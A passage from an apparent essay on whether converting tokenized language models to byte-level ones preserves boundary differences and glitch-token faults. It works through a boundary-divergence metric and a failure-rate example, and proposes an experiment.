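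One reply to the convergence argument is that models can still cut the same bytes differently. Haltiuk measures this by comparing where two models place their boundaries:

divergence = 1 − 2 × (shared boundaries) / (boundaries in the first + boundaries in the second).

The toy tokenizers from the first section cut "lowest" as low|e|s|t and l|o|w|est. Counting the end of the word, each has four boundaries and they share two, so the divergence is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Haltiuk found high divergence between some model families, but almost none between Bolmo and the tokenizer it came from. *The Right Byte First* (2026) reports that H-Net's developers converted Llama 3.2 3B and also trained it on the original token boundaries. If developers move to byte-level models by converting their current ones, many of today's differences in boundaries could therefore remain. However, nobody has shown that different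 boundaries lead to different errors, and Haltiuk has only proposed experiments that would change a model's boundaries without changing its abilities.

Conversion may also preserve old faults. At each byte, Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest token from Olmo 3's vocabulary that ends there. If that token was under-trained, its nearly meaningless embedding still enters the model. The byte embeddings and later training may make this harmless, but there seems to be no published search for glitch tokens in Bolmo. The conversion by Zhang and colleagues can't have this problem because it deletes the longer tokens.

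It may also be better to have fewer failures than more varied ones. Suppose two tokenized models each fail independently on 10% of unusual inputs, while two byte-level models fail on the same 4%. Someone who uses one model is better off with a byte-level model. Someone who compares two models and investigates every disagreement misses failures on 1% of these inputs with the tokenized pair and 4% with the byte-level pair. Byte-level models would be better for that person only if their shared failure rate were below 1%. Real tokenized models don't fail independently, so the case for byte-level models is stronger than this example suggests.

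There may also be little variety to lose. Many current vocabularies overlap heavily or descend from one another, and models with different tokenizers already share many mistakes, both on styled text and on ordinary benchmarks. The clearest losses would be on inputs such as glitch tokens, where a second tokenizer does help, but byte-level models should remove those failures anyway.

An experiment like TokSuite could test the argument directly. Researchers would train several tokenized models and several byte-level models that cut text in different ways, all on the same training text. They would then count how often pairs of models within each group fail on the same questions.
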